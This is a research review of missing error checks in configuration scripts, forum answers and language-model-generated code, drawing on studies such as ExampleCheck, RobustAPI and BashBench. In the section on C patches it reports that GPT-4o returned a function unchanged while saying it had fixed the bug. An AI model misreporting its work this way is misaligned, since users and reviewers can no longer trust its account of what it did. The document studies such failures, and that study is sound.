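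Of the 298 cookbooks (Chef's packages of scripts), 92, or 31%, contained at least one non-idempotent step. Overall, 263 of the 4,112 steps were non-idempotent. The researchers favored popular cookbooks, wanted a good number with shell commands, and included several versions of the same cookbook, so the 31% isn't a rate for Chef scripts in general.

One of the faults came from a check for the wrong file. The script installs Tomcat, a web server, in 25 steps. Step 16 copies the settings files into place as the user `tomcat`, but only if `tomcat6.conf` doesn't exist. Step 21 runs as the administrator and rewrites one of the copied files, which the administrator then owns. Step 23 creates `tomcat6.conf`. If the script stops after step 21 or 22, `tomcat6.conf` doesn't exist yet, so the next run tries to copy all the settings files again. It fails because the user `tomcat` doesn't have permission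 to overwrite the administrator's file. Only 2 of the 23 test cases for this script revealed the fault, and a single complete run would never have revealed it.

In *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts*, Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar (2016) applied a related method to 101 modules for Puppet, a similar tool, and found five previously unknown problems. The two studies chose and tested their scripts differently, so the smaller number doesn't show that Puppet scripts are safer.

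A Puppet module for GlassFish, another server program, had a fault much like Tomcat's. Before extracting the downloaded archive, the module checked whether GlassFish was installed, not whether the files had already been extracted. If the first run stopped after extraction but before installation, the second run extracted the archive again. The `unzip` command prompted for confirmation to replace the existing files, received none and returned an error. Puppet skips any step that depends on a failed one, so the installation could never finish. An option that makes `unzip` update existing files avoids the error.

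These scripts were written for tools that run the same script repeatedly, and some still broke on the second run. Installation guides are often written with a single run in mind and may well break more often when rerun, but neither study tested any.

The used machines in these experiments contained only the original system and whatever the script's own first run had added, with no edited settings or unrelated programs. The line `cp config.example config` is idempotent, so it would pass such a test even though it would overwrite a config file that the user had edited. Chef's design even treats some overwriting as correct. Hummer and colleagues explain that administrators rerun the scripts partly to undo changes made outside Chef. This keeps a company's servers consistent, but on a personal computer it could erase a month of adjustments.

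### Testing tutorials automatically

Mirhosseini and Parnin recommend that publishers test their tutorials automatically. Tutorial writers would add short annotations to the code blocks, such as which user should run a command and what output to expect, and a program would rerun the tutorial from time to time. This would catch many expired keys, dead links and missing steps before readers run into them. One of the experts had wanted such a system for some time but called it "a fairly hard problem". Another had already corrected some tutorials after trying Docable.

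The researchers also mention their tool opunit, which could check whether a machine meets a tutorial's prerequisites before the first command runs. A reader without a database server would then find out at the start rather than halfway through.

Automatic testing on new machines would still miss harm to existing files. It might also lead writers to remove a safeguard, because the easiest way to make a tutorial pass is to suppress its prompts. Mirhosseini and Parnin suggest using flags such as `-y` when a prompt is unrelated to the lesson, which helps beginners who don't know what to answer.

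Running each tutorial twice on the same machine would catch more problems. With the install snippet, it would expose the three commands that fail on a second run, but not the overwritten settings. To detect the overwriting, the test would have to edit `config` after the first run and check that the edit is still there after the second. Docable's annotations have no built-in way to do this.

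## Missing checks in forum answers, measured against working code

Many forum answers contain only fragments of code that won't run without the surrounding program. Several groups of researchers have therefore used software to analyze this code without running it and compare it with working programs.

In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (2018), Zhang and colleagues checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts containing Java code for API (application programming interface) misuse, which means calling a library function in a way that breaks its usage rules, such as without a required check or exception handler. Their tool, ExampleCheck, takes its rules from more than 380,000 Java repositories on GitHub. It found potential misuse in 31% of the posts.

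### From common usage to a rule

ExampleCheck works on one library function at a time. Java's `File.createNewFile` is a useful example because its rule calls for an existence check. The function creates an empty file, or returns `false` if a file with that name already exists. A forum answer might use it like this:

```
File file = new File("config");
file.createNewFile();
```

The tool first collects GitHub code that calls the same function. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an earlier draft of the study, shows how the tool processes one such piece of code, which writes a project's settings to a file. The tool discards the statements that have little to do with creating the file and reduces the rest to a sequence of function calls and control structures, such as `if` and `try`. It also records the condition under which each call runs. The program creates the file only if a template is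 called `props.txt` and the new file doesn't exist yet. The tool drops the condition about the template's name, which matters only to this project, and keeps `!file.exists()`.

The tool then looks for sequences and conditions that recur across projects. Programmers can write the same condition in several ways, so a logic solver identifies the equivalent ones. For a whole number, for example, being greater than −1 is the same as being at least 0. By default, the draft's version of the tool proposes a pattern if about half or more of the relevant GitHub code follows it.

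People then review the proposed patterns, because common practice can be wrong or incomplete. In *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined from GitHub* (2018), Reinhardt, Zhang and colleagues checked 245 patterns for 100 popular functions against online documentation and kept 180.

The draft's rule for `createNewFile` requires either a check that the file doesn't exist or a check of the return value. The two lines above have neither, so the tool would flag them. Of the draft's 848 posts that called this function, 337 (40%) broke the rule.

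Breaking this rule isn't always a bug. A program that only needs the file to exist can ignore the returned value, much as `mkdir -p` ignores an existing directory. But a program that then writes default settings to the file needs to check whether the file is new, because otherwise it could overwrite a user's changes.

### Missing conditions, handlers and calls

The published study attributes misuse to missing control constructs, missing or misordered calls, and incorrect guard conditions (the tests that decide whether a call runs). The draft, which covered 30 functions and 31,801 posts, gives more detailed counts.

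| Type of misuse | Example | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or incorrect condition before a call | Asking for the first key of a map (a lookup table) that may be empty | 5,488 |
| Missing exception handling | Writing to a file channel that another part of the program may have closed | 2,985 |
| Missing check on a returned value | Using the result of a lookup that may be null | 1,077 |
| Missing call | Reading from a buffer without first returning to its start | 580 |
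| Calls in the wrong order | Setting an Android screen's content before calling the parent class | 129 |

The first three types fit the description of happy-path bias and are much more common than missing or misordered calls. But the table leaves out the largest group, 7,149 posts in which the code formatted a date without specifying a locale, the setting for a country's language and conventions. This can produce a badly formed date, but adding a check or handler wouldn't fix it. Such posts help explain why the draft flagged 51% of its posts, compared with 31% in the published study, which used a different set of functions.

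Rates also vary widely between functions. Of the draft's posts that used `Iterator.next`, which fetches the next item in a collection, only 10% failed to check that another item existed. Of those that used `HashMap.get`, which looks up a value and returns null if it isn't there, 76% lacked a suitable check. This is probably because authors copy the check for another item as part of the usual loop over a collection, but have to remember to add a null check after a lookup.

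The published study found that accepted or upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than others. In its draft, 51% of the posts that were accepted or had more upvotes than downvotes contained potential misuse, compared with 50% of the rest. The code in one accepted answer, which had six upvotes, created an empty map and then requested its first key, which always causes an exception. The answer's author presumably only wanted to show which function to call.

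### How many of the warnings are right

A program that analyzes code fragments will raise some false alarms. Reinhardt and colleagues report that two of them inspected 400 flagged posts by hand and confirmed misuse in 289, or 72%. If the same share applied to all the flagged posts, about 22% of the 217,818 posts would contain misuse, not counting any that the tool missed.

"Confirmed" here means that the code could crash or leak resources if somebody copied it unchanged into a project, not that it fails in the example itself. Many of the unreliable examples used simplified, made-up data. Such code can work with that data and still fail on unusual input.

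The draft gives more detail on its false alarms. In a separate sample of 574 posts, the tool wrongly flagged 42. In 21 of these, the text around the code mentioned the missing call or condition. The tool ignored that text, but a careful reader would notice the warning, and it would at least be in the training data of a language model pretrained on the whole page. The tool flagged another 15 because it compared sequences too crudely. One of these programs looked up only keys it had just taken from the same map, so no key could be absent, which is the case the rule was meant to cover.

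In three posts, the required call or condition was in the function that called the flagged code. ExampleCheck partly addresses this by combining functions within a snippet before checking them, but it can't include the program a reader will paste the snippet into. If that program already catches the exception, the snippet may be safe there without its own handler.

### Posts that change after a study

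Stack Overflow users can edit answers, so each study describes the posts as they were when the researchers obtained the data. The draft used a copy from October 2016. Since then, users could have added missing checks to old answers or posted new answers that lack checks.

Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies with newer data, and four produced significantly different results. The two that held up both dealt with misuse of Java's cryptography functions. Of the six, these two are the closest to ExampleCheck, which the paper did not repeat. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that these results were stable because identifying and fixing such faults takes an expert. Adding a null check requires less expertise, so findings about ordinary omissions may not be as stable.

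The original study found security weaknesses in 11,748 C and C++ snippets, using data from December 2018. Jallow and Bugiel found them in 30,254 snippets using data from June 2022, an increase of 158%, although the number of snippets with at least five lines had grown by only 30%. Part of the rise in flagged snippets may come from changes in method, because Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of Cppcheck, the program that detects the weaknesses, and had to replace the original way of identifying C and C++ code.

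Editing had repaired few of these snippets. In the newer data, 81% of the snippets with weaknesses had never been revised, and only 7.4% of those with three or more revisions had improved. These figures concern security weaknesses in other languages, so they can't be used to correct ExampleCheck's 31%, but they make it risky to assume that the community has since fixed most of the omissions. The number of new Java snippets peaked between 2013 and 2018, so much of the forum's Java code probably dates from the years around the ExampleCheck study.

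### Checks that developers add afterwards

Some developers add the missing checks when they reuse an answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples*, looked for such changes by comparing Stack Overflow examples with similar code in 50,826 GitHub projects that had at least five stars. They kept only matches that appeared on GitHub after the post, which left 14,124 examples. For 629 of these, the GitHub code linked to the post, which is good evidence that a developer had copied the example.

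The GitHub code had a new condition, such as an `if` statement that handles an unusual case or rejects invalid input, in 34% of the 14,124 examples and in 22% of the 629 examples with a link. The researchers also list exception handling and type conversion among the frequent changes.

The 22% is the safer estimate of repairs by hand, because some of the matches without links may be code that people wrote independently. For the other 78% of credited examples, the comparison found no added condition, although some of them won't have needed one. An example counted if any of its matches had a new condition, so the figures don't give the share of individual copies that developers improved. The net change in checks is also unknown, because the figures leave out conditions that developers removed, and one of the study's categories combines adding a try/catch block with deleting one.

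A small experiment suggests that people often overlook these repairs. It tested ExampleStack, a browser extension that shows similar GitHub code beside a Stack Overflow example. Sixteen programmers, mostly graduate students, marked what they would change before reusing an example. Each did one task with the extension and one without it, when they could search the web instead. They proposed 15 changes to make the code safer with ExampleStack and 5 without it.

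In one task, everyone who used the extension added a null check for the input, but only one person without it did. A participant who had seen the check in other projects wrote, "I would have completely forgotten about the null check". Ying and Robillard's participants had left such additions to the reader, but many readers in this experiment made them only after seeing someone else's version.

### The same omissions in working Java code

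The ExampleStack figures suggest that working code contains some checks that forum answers lack. ExampleCheck's 31% doesn't show whether forum answers are worse overall, because it covers only forum posts, and the code that supplied its rules sometimes breaks them too. Researchers would need to apply the same rules to both forum answers and working code.

Files should be closed in a `finally` block, and the draft has counts of this for both forum answers and working code. Of the Stack Overflow examples that used either of two file-closing functions, 83% had no `finally` block, so about 17% had one. On GitHub, 17% of the code calling one of these functions, `PrintWriter.close`, did so in a `finally` block. The forum figure combines two functions, so the comparison is not exact, but the counts give no sign that working code uses `finally` more often.

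`FileChannel.write`, which writes data to a file, gives a similar result. The draft's rules require a try/catch block around the call and a call to close the channel afterwards. Of 3,277 GitHub methods (functions belonging to a class) that used it, only 1,245 closed the channel, so at least 62% broke one of the rules. The draft flagged 21 of 38 forum posts, or 55%, but 38 posts are too few for the difference to mean much.

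The GitHub baseline also depends on how researchers measure it. *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance* (Zhang, 2019) gives later figures for the same function, based on the 380,000 repositories used in the published study instead of the draft's 7.8 million. Of 2,230 GitHub snippets, 82% had a try/catch block, compared with 43% in the draft, but only 57% closed the channel. The number with a try/catch block rose from 1,425 to 1,829 even though the published study used far fewer repositories, so the counting method had probably changed too.

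GitHub code may also perform some of these checks in a different function, just as a forum reader's program may. A tool can therefore raise some of the same false alarms on methods taken from working programs as on forum snippets. This is another reason to compare violation rates measured with the same tool, rather than count every forum violation as a difference from working code.

### Unchecked commands in GitHub shell scripts

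Working shell scripts omit many checks too. In *Bash in the Wild*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 1,352,768 scripts for Bash, a widely used shell, from 516,659 GitHub repositories, and 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 shell repositories with the most stars. They inspected both sets with ShellCheck, which looks for known mistakes in shell scripts without running them.

| Share of scripts | General collection | Top 1,000 repositories |
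|---|---|---|
| At least one ShellCheck report, excluding style | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| Use `cd` to change directory | 38.1% | 20.2% |
| Report of a `cd` whose failure the script doesn't handle | 21.5% | 8.1% |
| Report of missing quotes that can split a value at spaces | 20.9% | 9.5% |

The unchecked `cd`, the same fault as in the install snippet's `cd notes` line, was the most common report in the general collection. Dividing the third row by the second suggests that roughly half of the general scripts that use `cd`, and about 40% of those in the top repositories, leave at least one use unchecked.

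Leaving out quotes is another happy-path assumption, because the script works until a file name contains a space. Dong and colleagues read 200 bug fixes and found that quoting and the handling of files, paths and directories were the top sources of bugs. However, many of the problems ShellCheck reports never cause a failure, so the 80.9% is not the share of scripts that are broken. A clean report also doesn't mean that a script is safe to run twice, since ShellCheck has no information about which files on a machine contain a user's edits.

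These figures don't establish that tutorials are worse than working scripts, because Mirhosseini and Parnin judged tutorials by whether their commands succeeded, which can't be compared with ShellCheck's reports. Testing the difference would require running ShellCheck on the commands from a large set of tutorials, allowing for snippets that are only part of a script.

The evidence suggests that forum answers omit some checks more often than working code does, but it doesn't show a general gap. Developers add conditions to a substantial minority of the examples they reuse, yet GitHub code leaves out `finally` blocks about as often as forum answers do. A model that writes `cd` without checking whether it worked could have learned this from a tutorial or from hundreds of thousands of working scripts that also omit the check.

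## Missing checks in generated programs

An early test of language models also used questions from Stack Overflow. In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang (2024) asked several models 1,208 of these questions, which covered 18 Java functions such as `File.createNewFile`. They checked the answers against 41 usage rules from the research behind ExampleCheck, including the rule that a program should check whether a file exists before creating it.

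### Forum questions put to models

The benchmark, RobustAPI, presents each question in three ways: on its own, after a worked example about an unrelated function, and after a correct example of the relevant function. The table gives the share of compilable answers that broke a rule.

| Model | No example | Unrelated example | Correct example of the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 68% | 39% |
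| GPT-4 | 69% | 70% | 54% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 46% | 58% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (instruct) | 48% | 59% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 61% | 64% |

Llama 2's 7% means little, because only about 110 of its answers compiled. GPT-4 broke the rules more often than GPT-3.5, even though it is better at programming. The paper's headline figure for GPT-4 is 62% rather than 69% because it is a share of all the questions, including those for which GPT-4 produced no compilable code.

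These rates aren't comparable with ExampleCheck's 31% for forum posts, because Zhong and Wang kept a question only if its human answer contained misuse. The human failure rate on this set is therefore 100% by design. This selection makes the benchmark demanding, but it probably exaggerates how often the models would make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee safe code either. Zhong and Wang's own example of correct usage opens, reads and closes a file inside one `try` block. If the read fails, Java jumps to the `catch` block and skips the line that closes the file, so the file stays open.

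Zhong and Wang found that giving GPT-3.5 a correct example cut its misuse rate from 63% to 39%. When they replaced the example with the usage rules in words, the rate was 65%. GPT-3.5 could therefore often write the check, but it didn't do so by default, and stating the rules was not enough to change that.

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023) found an even higher rate in *From Misuse to Mastery*. They reviewed ChatGPT's code for 92 tasks and judged the exception handling incomplete in 81. In four, the code handled an exception incorrectly, for example by catching the wrong type.

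Neither result shows how people would have done on the same tasks. Researchers have since compared generated functions with the human-written originals, run static analysis on generated patches and tested tools that add the missing code.

### Generated Java compared with human code

*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison. It uses 230 Java tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. A model receives a description of the function, its first line and some of the surrounding code, and writes the rest. The reference implementation, used for comparison, is the human-written version in the original project.

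The researchers tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeekCoder. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That was small even for 2024, when these models came out. Each model wrote one version of each of 230 functions. Depending on the model, between 153 and 172 versions compiled, and the researchers scored only those.

The researchers counted conditions, the smallest true-or-false tests in statements such as `if`, `for` and `while`. The reference implementations averaged about 2.0 conditions each, while the models' versions averaged between 1.39 and 1.78. Across the four models, an average of 43.1% of outputs were less robust than the reference by the researchers' index, 42.9% were equal and 14.1% were more robust. The share of less robust outputs was 45.8% for the smaller Qwen model and 33.9% for the larger one.

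Try/catch blocks showed no such gap, appearing in 1% to 3% of the generated functions and 2% to 3% of the human ones. The measured difference is therefore in conditions. But 3% of 170 functions is only about five, too few to show whether the models leave out handlers where people would write them. The need for exception handling depends heavily on the choice of tasks, which also matters when interpreting ChatGPT's 81 incomplete tasks out of 92.

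### What the robustness index counts

The 43.1% comes from the Relative Robustness Index, which compares the conditions in an output with those in the reference:

```
index = (shared conditions + extra conditions) / reference conditions - 1
```

"Shared" conditions appear in both the output and the reference, and "extra" conditions appear only in the output. A negative index means the output is less robust than the reference.

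Suppose a function returns the first word of a name. The reference tests whether the name is null and whether it is empty, so it has two conditions. An output with only the null test has one shared condition and no extras, so it scores (1 + 0) / 2 - 1 = -0.5.

Now suppose the output also tests whether a debugging option is on, and prints a message if it is. This test has nothing to do with the name, but it counts as an extra condition, so the score rises to (1 + 1) / 2 - 1 = 0. According to the index, the output is as robust as the reference, even though it still doesn't check for an empty name.

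The full formula multiplies the extra conditions by a weight, which Li and colleagues set to 1. With that weight, the shared and extra conditions add up to the total number of distinct conditions in the output, so it no longer matters which of them match the reference. The 43.1% is therefore the share of outputs with fewer conditions than the reference.

Fewer conditions can mean missing checks, but not always, because the count includes the tests that control loops. If the reference steps through a list with a counter and the output calls a library function that does the same job, the output has one fewer condition but is no less safe.

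The researchers also read 400 of the outputs with a negative index and sorted the problems by type. Over 90% were missing conditions, most commonly null checks. Others included missing tests for a specific value, such as an array length of zero, and for whether a number was within range. This result is partly due to the selection, since these outputs were sampled because they had too few conditions. Still, the researchers found many real omissions behind the low scores.

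About 70% of the problems were in the first line of the function, where programmers usually check their inputs. The researchers recorded only the first problem in each output, which biases the count toward early lines. But the pattern is plausible because the typical generated function in this group starts on the main task without first checking its inputs.

### How close the models came to writing "if"

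A language model scores every possible next token. This study used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score. A check could therefore be missing even though the model had given it a fairly high score.

Li and colleagues looked at 250 places where a function lacked a condition that the reference had. In 69% of them, "if" was the second or third most likely token to start the line. For the smaller Qwen model, it was second in 50% of cases and third in 32%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a practice that is common in the training text but not the most common can disappear from the output, as a later section explains.

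The ranking doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the models inherently recognize the need for a condition. "If" is a common way to start a line of Java, so it may rank highly in many places where no check belongs, and the researchers didn't report its rank in such places. A rank also doesn't show how close the scores were, since the second most likely token could have a probability of 40% or 1%.

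### Two repairs and their side effects

The researchers built two repairs on these findings and named them RobGen. Neither requires retraining the model.

The first method raises the score of "if" while the model is writing, whenever "if" is the second or third most likely token. It adds a fixed amount for each place below first. For the smaller DeepSeekCoder model the amount is 2.10, so "if" gains 2.10 from second place and 4.20 from third. The researchers chose amounts large enough to close 90% of the gaps they had seen where checks were missing.

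The second repair works on the finished function. If the first line has no `if`, the program inserts one and has the model complete the condition, given the code before and after it. The program then discards conditions that are incomplete or don't fit the surrounding code.

The table shows the average number of conditions per function with each repair. The reference implementations had 2.03.

| Model | No repair | Raising the score of "if" | Inserting "if" afterwards | Both |
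|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 1.37 | 2.87 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 1.45 | 2.99 | 2.42 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.97 | 5.40 | 2.67 | 5.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.76 | 2.93 | 2.48 | 3.22 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.83 | 4.27 | 2.47 | 4.49 |

The starting values differ from the earlier ones, apparently because this experiment covered all 230 tasks and not just the outputs that compiled.

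Every repair led the models to write more conditions than the human developers had. With the first repair, the smaller Qwen model wrote more than twice as many. This supports the doubt about the ranking, because "if" must have ranked second or third in many places where a person had written no condition.

Li and colleagues report that RobGen reduced the proportion of less robust code by 20%. But any added condition raises the index, so a tool that inserts conditions will almost inevitably improve it. A better test is the share of the reference's conditions that also appear in the output. For the smaller Qwen model, that share rose from 42% to 50% with the first repair, a modest gain given that the repair added more than three conditions per function.

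The repairs did not consistently improve performance on unit tests, which run a function on sample inputs and check the results. With the first repair, the share of tasks passed rose from 45.7% to 47.8% for the larger DeepSeekCoder but fell from 39.1% to 37.0% for the smaller Qwen model. Some individual results were good. In one, the first repair led the larger DeepSeekCoder to check that a file existed before using it, which the reference did not do.

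The researchers also tried a prompt that asks for input validation, boundary checks and error handling. It changed the average number of conditions by between -0.07 and +0.32. Together with GPT-3.5's response to written rules on RobustAPI, this result suggests that general reminders have little effect on models of this generation.

### Scripts for construction sites

Missing checks matter more when the person requesting a program can't read its code. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts the code without studying it. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) simulated construction workers asking a language model for safety tools, such as an app that works out whether a 15-foot trench needs a shield.

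Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a worker. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each turned every request into a Python script, for a total of 450 scripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged whether each script had error handling, such as a try/except block. Two software developers graded a random sample of 90 scripts, and their judgments agreed closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

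| Model | Scripts that ran | Scripts with error handling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 94.7% | 3.3% |
| All | 85.3% | 16.0% |

GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran successfully most often, but it was also the model least likely to include error handling. It would therefore have ranked first in a test that only ran each script once.

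The 16% is hard to interpret, though, because the instructions removed much of the need for error handling. They banned Python's `input()` function, which reads a value from the user, and required the models to write realistic values into the script for any missing information. A calculation with fixed, valid numbers needs few checks, but the script becomes fragile when someone adapts it to take real measurements. Uddin also had no human-written scripts for comparison, and the three models were small or already old by 2026.

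Of the 384 scripts that ran, 174 (45%) applied the safety regulations incorrectly. One example in the grading guide is a scaffold calculation that uses a safety factor of 2 where the regulations require 4. Error handling would not have solved this more serious problem either, because such scripts run without raising an error.

### Patches for C projects

The evidence is more favorable to the models in one respect when they change existing software. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested models on 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects, of which 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. Each model received the old version of the file, the name of the function and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt.

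The researchers then ran Clang's static analyzer, which looks for likely faults without running the program, on both the human and the generated versions.

| Warning | Human | GPT-4o | Ministral 3 (14B) | Qwen3-Coder (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a pointer that may be null | 23 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Unsafe conversion between types | 34 | 64 | 72 | 9 |
| Name that doesn't exist in the project | 0 | 31 | 50 | 20 |
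| Syntax and similar errors | 0 | 40 | 45 | 1 |
| All warnings | 61 | 159 | 188 | 53 |

Qwen3-Coder's code had fewer warnings than the human developers' code, but mainly because the model wrote less of it. For 44 of the changes, it returned either a partial patch or an empty one, which adds no new faults for the analyzer to find. For another 14, the researchers' computer didn't have enough memory to run the model.

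Code from all three models had fewer null-pointer warnings than code from the human developers. These warnings are the closest to a missing check, so the result conflicts with the usual account of happy-path bias. But it doesn't show that the models were more careful. Chong and colleagues caution that code that fails to compile can have fewer warnings because the analyzer can't examine it properly. They manually counted 15 cases in which GPT-4o left the code unchanged and 29 in which it used names that don't exist. Most of GPT-4o's additional warnings concerned type conversions, missing names and syntax, which are ordinary mistakes and not signs of happy-path bias.

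In one task, the bug was a missing check. A function that looks up entries in a table could crash the program if an entry's key was null, and the developers had fixed this by testing the key first. GPT-4o returned the function unchanged, with a message that it had fixed the bug.

The projects' own tests often missed such failures. GPT-4o's patches passed the test suite in 124 of the 143 cases where the researchers could run it, but manual inspection found only 69 of its 212 patches correct. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so a patch that does nothing can still pass.

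### Tools that add exception handling

Several research groups have built tools to add the missing code. *Seeker* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the job among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first splits the program into pieces, and the second finds lines likely to fail. The third looks up possible exceptions in a catalogue based on Java's documentation, the fourth ranks them, and the fifth writes the handlers.

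The researchers tested Seeker on 750 Java snippets they selected as fragile. It detected 91% of the code that needed protection, compared with 13% for a plain request to handle exceptions. A language model rated 92% of Seeker's try/catch blocks as good practice, compared with 24% for the plain request. Without the catalogue, Seeker's results dropped to 48% for detection and 46% for good practice.

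The paper's illustration of Seeker shows why a favorable review may not be enough. A function trims the spaces from a piece of text and crashes if the text is null. Seeker adds a handler that prints "NullPointer" and returns. This prevents the crash, but the calling function gets no signal that the text wasn't trimmed. Testing for null at the start would have been simpler, and the function could then have reported the problem to its caller.

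*CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) later tested Seeker more strictly, on 100 cases of exception handling from four Android apps. Each case came with unit tests that trigger the exception, and a handler passed only if the app then behaved as the tests required. With GPT-4o, Seeker passed 15% of the cases and a plain request passed 13%. Ren and colleagues' tool, which mostly just rethrew the exception, passed 9%.

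Tao and colleagues' tool, CatchAll, passed 29%. It gives the model information from the rest of the project and from other projects: which functions call the code in question, which exceptions similar calls have raised elsewhere, and examples of how other developers handled them. The record of past exceptions mattered most, since CatchAll passed only 9% without it. As with RobustAPI, specific information about the function helped a great deal.

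The 29% result warrants some caution. The best competing tool, RepoCoder, passed 25%, only four fewer cases. To exclude answers the models had seen in training, the researchers removed projects updated after the models' training data ended. As described, that filter would keep the older projects, which the models are more likely to have seen. The test also provides the `try` block and asks only for the `catch` block, so it doesn't measure whether a model would notice that the code needed exception handling.

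Tools like these also use more computation than a single request. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 66 techniques for improving generated code with simply generating several answers and keeping the one that scores best. Only one technique beat this alternative on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. Those techniques aimed at readability, speed or security, but the same comparison would be a useful test of Seeker's five agents.

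### Writing the check when a test demands it

Models do much better when somebody specifies the failure. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed code that throws exceptions, along with the conditions guarding it, from 304 Java methods. They then asked models to restore the missing code, given the stripped method and the developers' tests for the missing behavior. Most of the removed code was `if` statements, not try/catch blocks.

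One of these methods starts a fax service. The original does not start the service if it is already running, because a second start could erase its current state. The stripped version assumes that the service isn't already running, just as the install snippet assumed that `notes` wasn't already installed. The accompanying test starts the service twice and checks for an error.

Given only the method and the tests, GPT-5 Mini wrote code that passed all the developers' tests 82.7% of the time. The researchers' tool, ExCoder, raised this to 95.0%. ExCoder runs the tests, marks which lines they reach, and lists the variables and exception types available in the project. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B improved from 73.4% to 85.9% with ExCoder, and to 96.0% after up to four rounds of correcting its own errors.

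The added checks weren't always the right ones. When the researchers also ran about 77 automatically generated tests per method, GPT-5 Mini's success rate with ExCoder fell from 95.0% to 77.3%. Some of the code handled the developers' examples but behaved differently from the original code on other inputs. The original code's behavior was the standard for correctness in these tests, so some of the differences may be harmless.

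The high scores show that lack of skill is a poor explanation for many omissions, at least in short methods like these. But the models might not have included the checks unprompted, because a test that expects an error reveals that a check is missing and provides an input that should trigger it.

### How far the evidence lags behind the models

No published study appears to compare how often the leading models of late 2026 and human programmers omit checks on the same tasks. The 43.1% figure is for small models from 2024, and RobustAPI's rates are for models from 2023 or earlier. Most missing checks are reliability problems, but even Kadam's review of 628 studies, which runs to October 2026, leaves out reliability because researchers can seldom measure it on short programming tasks.

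In Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, which is indirect evidence that missing checks may have become less common. But on SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real projects, the leading coding agents produced working but insecure code in about four tasks out of ten. Results from the older studies are also mixed, since the larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one but GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5.

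*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyzed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models and repeatedly found weak input handling and missing boundary checks among the causes. It studied only programs with such errors, so it doesn't show what share of all generated programs lack a check. *PROBE* (2026) found that generated code was generally shorter and simpler than the reference solutions, except in Python, and that it frequently failed on edge cases.

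*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models, including GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, could predict what a program would do with a given input. The models did substantially worse when the input caused an exception. Predicting a failure is a different task from writing code to prevent one, but a model that can't predict a failure will probably be worse at writing code that prevents it.

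The clearest figures on coding agents, which write and submit whole changes with little human help, concern tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 changes that five agents had submitted to Java and Python projects. Tests failed to run error-handling code more consistently than any other part, with miss rates as high as 86% in Java and 81% in Python. The error handling was present, but the tests mostly followed the happy path, so a faulty handler could easily go unnoticed.

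## Missing checks in generated shell commands

Missing checks can do more damage in a shell script than in a Java program. An unhandled exception usually ends the Java program, but after a command fails, a shell by default runs the next one, which may delete or overwrite files. In *BashCoder-R1*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 952 shell tasks and then trained their own model to write safer scripts.

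### Working scripts with ShellCheck findings

Their benchmark, BashBench, has 773 tasks that need a single-line command and 179 that need a longer script. The tasks range from simple file operations to automating cloud services. For the functional score, a test program runs the model's code and checks whether it did what the task asked. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the test programs, and people reviewed every one. The researchers also counted code as clean if it had no syntax errors and ShellCheck reported nothing.

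The table gives the results for the 179 longer scripts.

| Model | Passed the functional test | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 91.06% | 12.29% | 11.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 92.74% | 32.96% | 31.28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.06% | 58.66% | 56.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) | 89.39% | 63.13% | 60.89% |
| BashCoder-R1 | 93.85% | 79.33% | 73.18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when it came out in 2025, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model from 2024, each passed 163 functional tests. But 105 of Claude's scripts were clean, compared with 22 of Qwen's. A benchmark with only functional tests would have given the two models the same score.

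The functional tests were no better at separating models on single-line commands. Seven models scored exactly 93.01%, passing 719 tests and failing the same 54, which had formatting or timing requirements that no model met. Among these seven, the share of clean commands ranged from 33% to 96%.

Some of the tests were also lenient. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, passed 695 of the single-line tests, but only 651 of its commands were free of syntax errors, so at least 44 passed despite having one. A test that accepts such code could easily also pass a command with a missing check.

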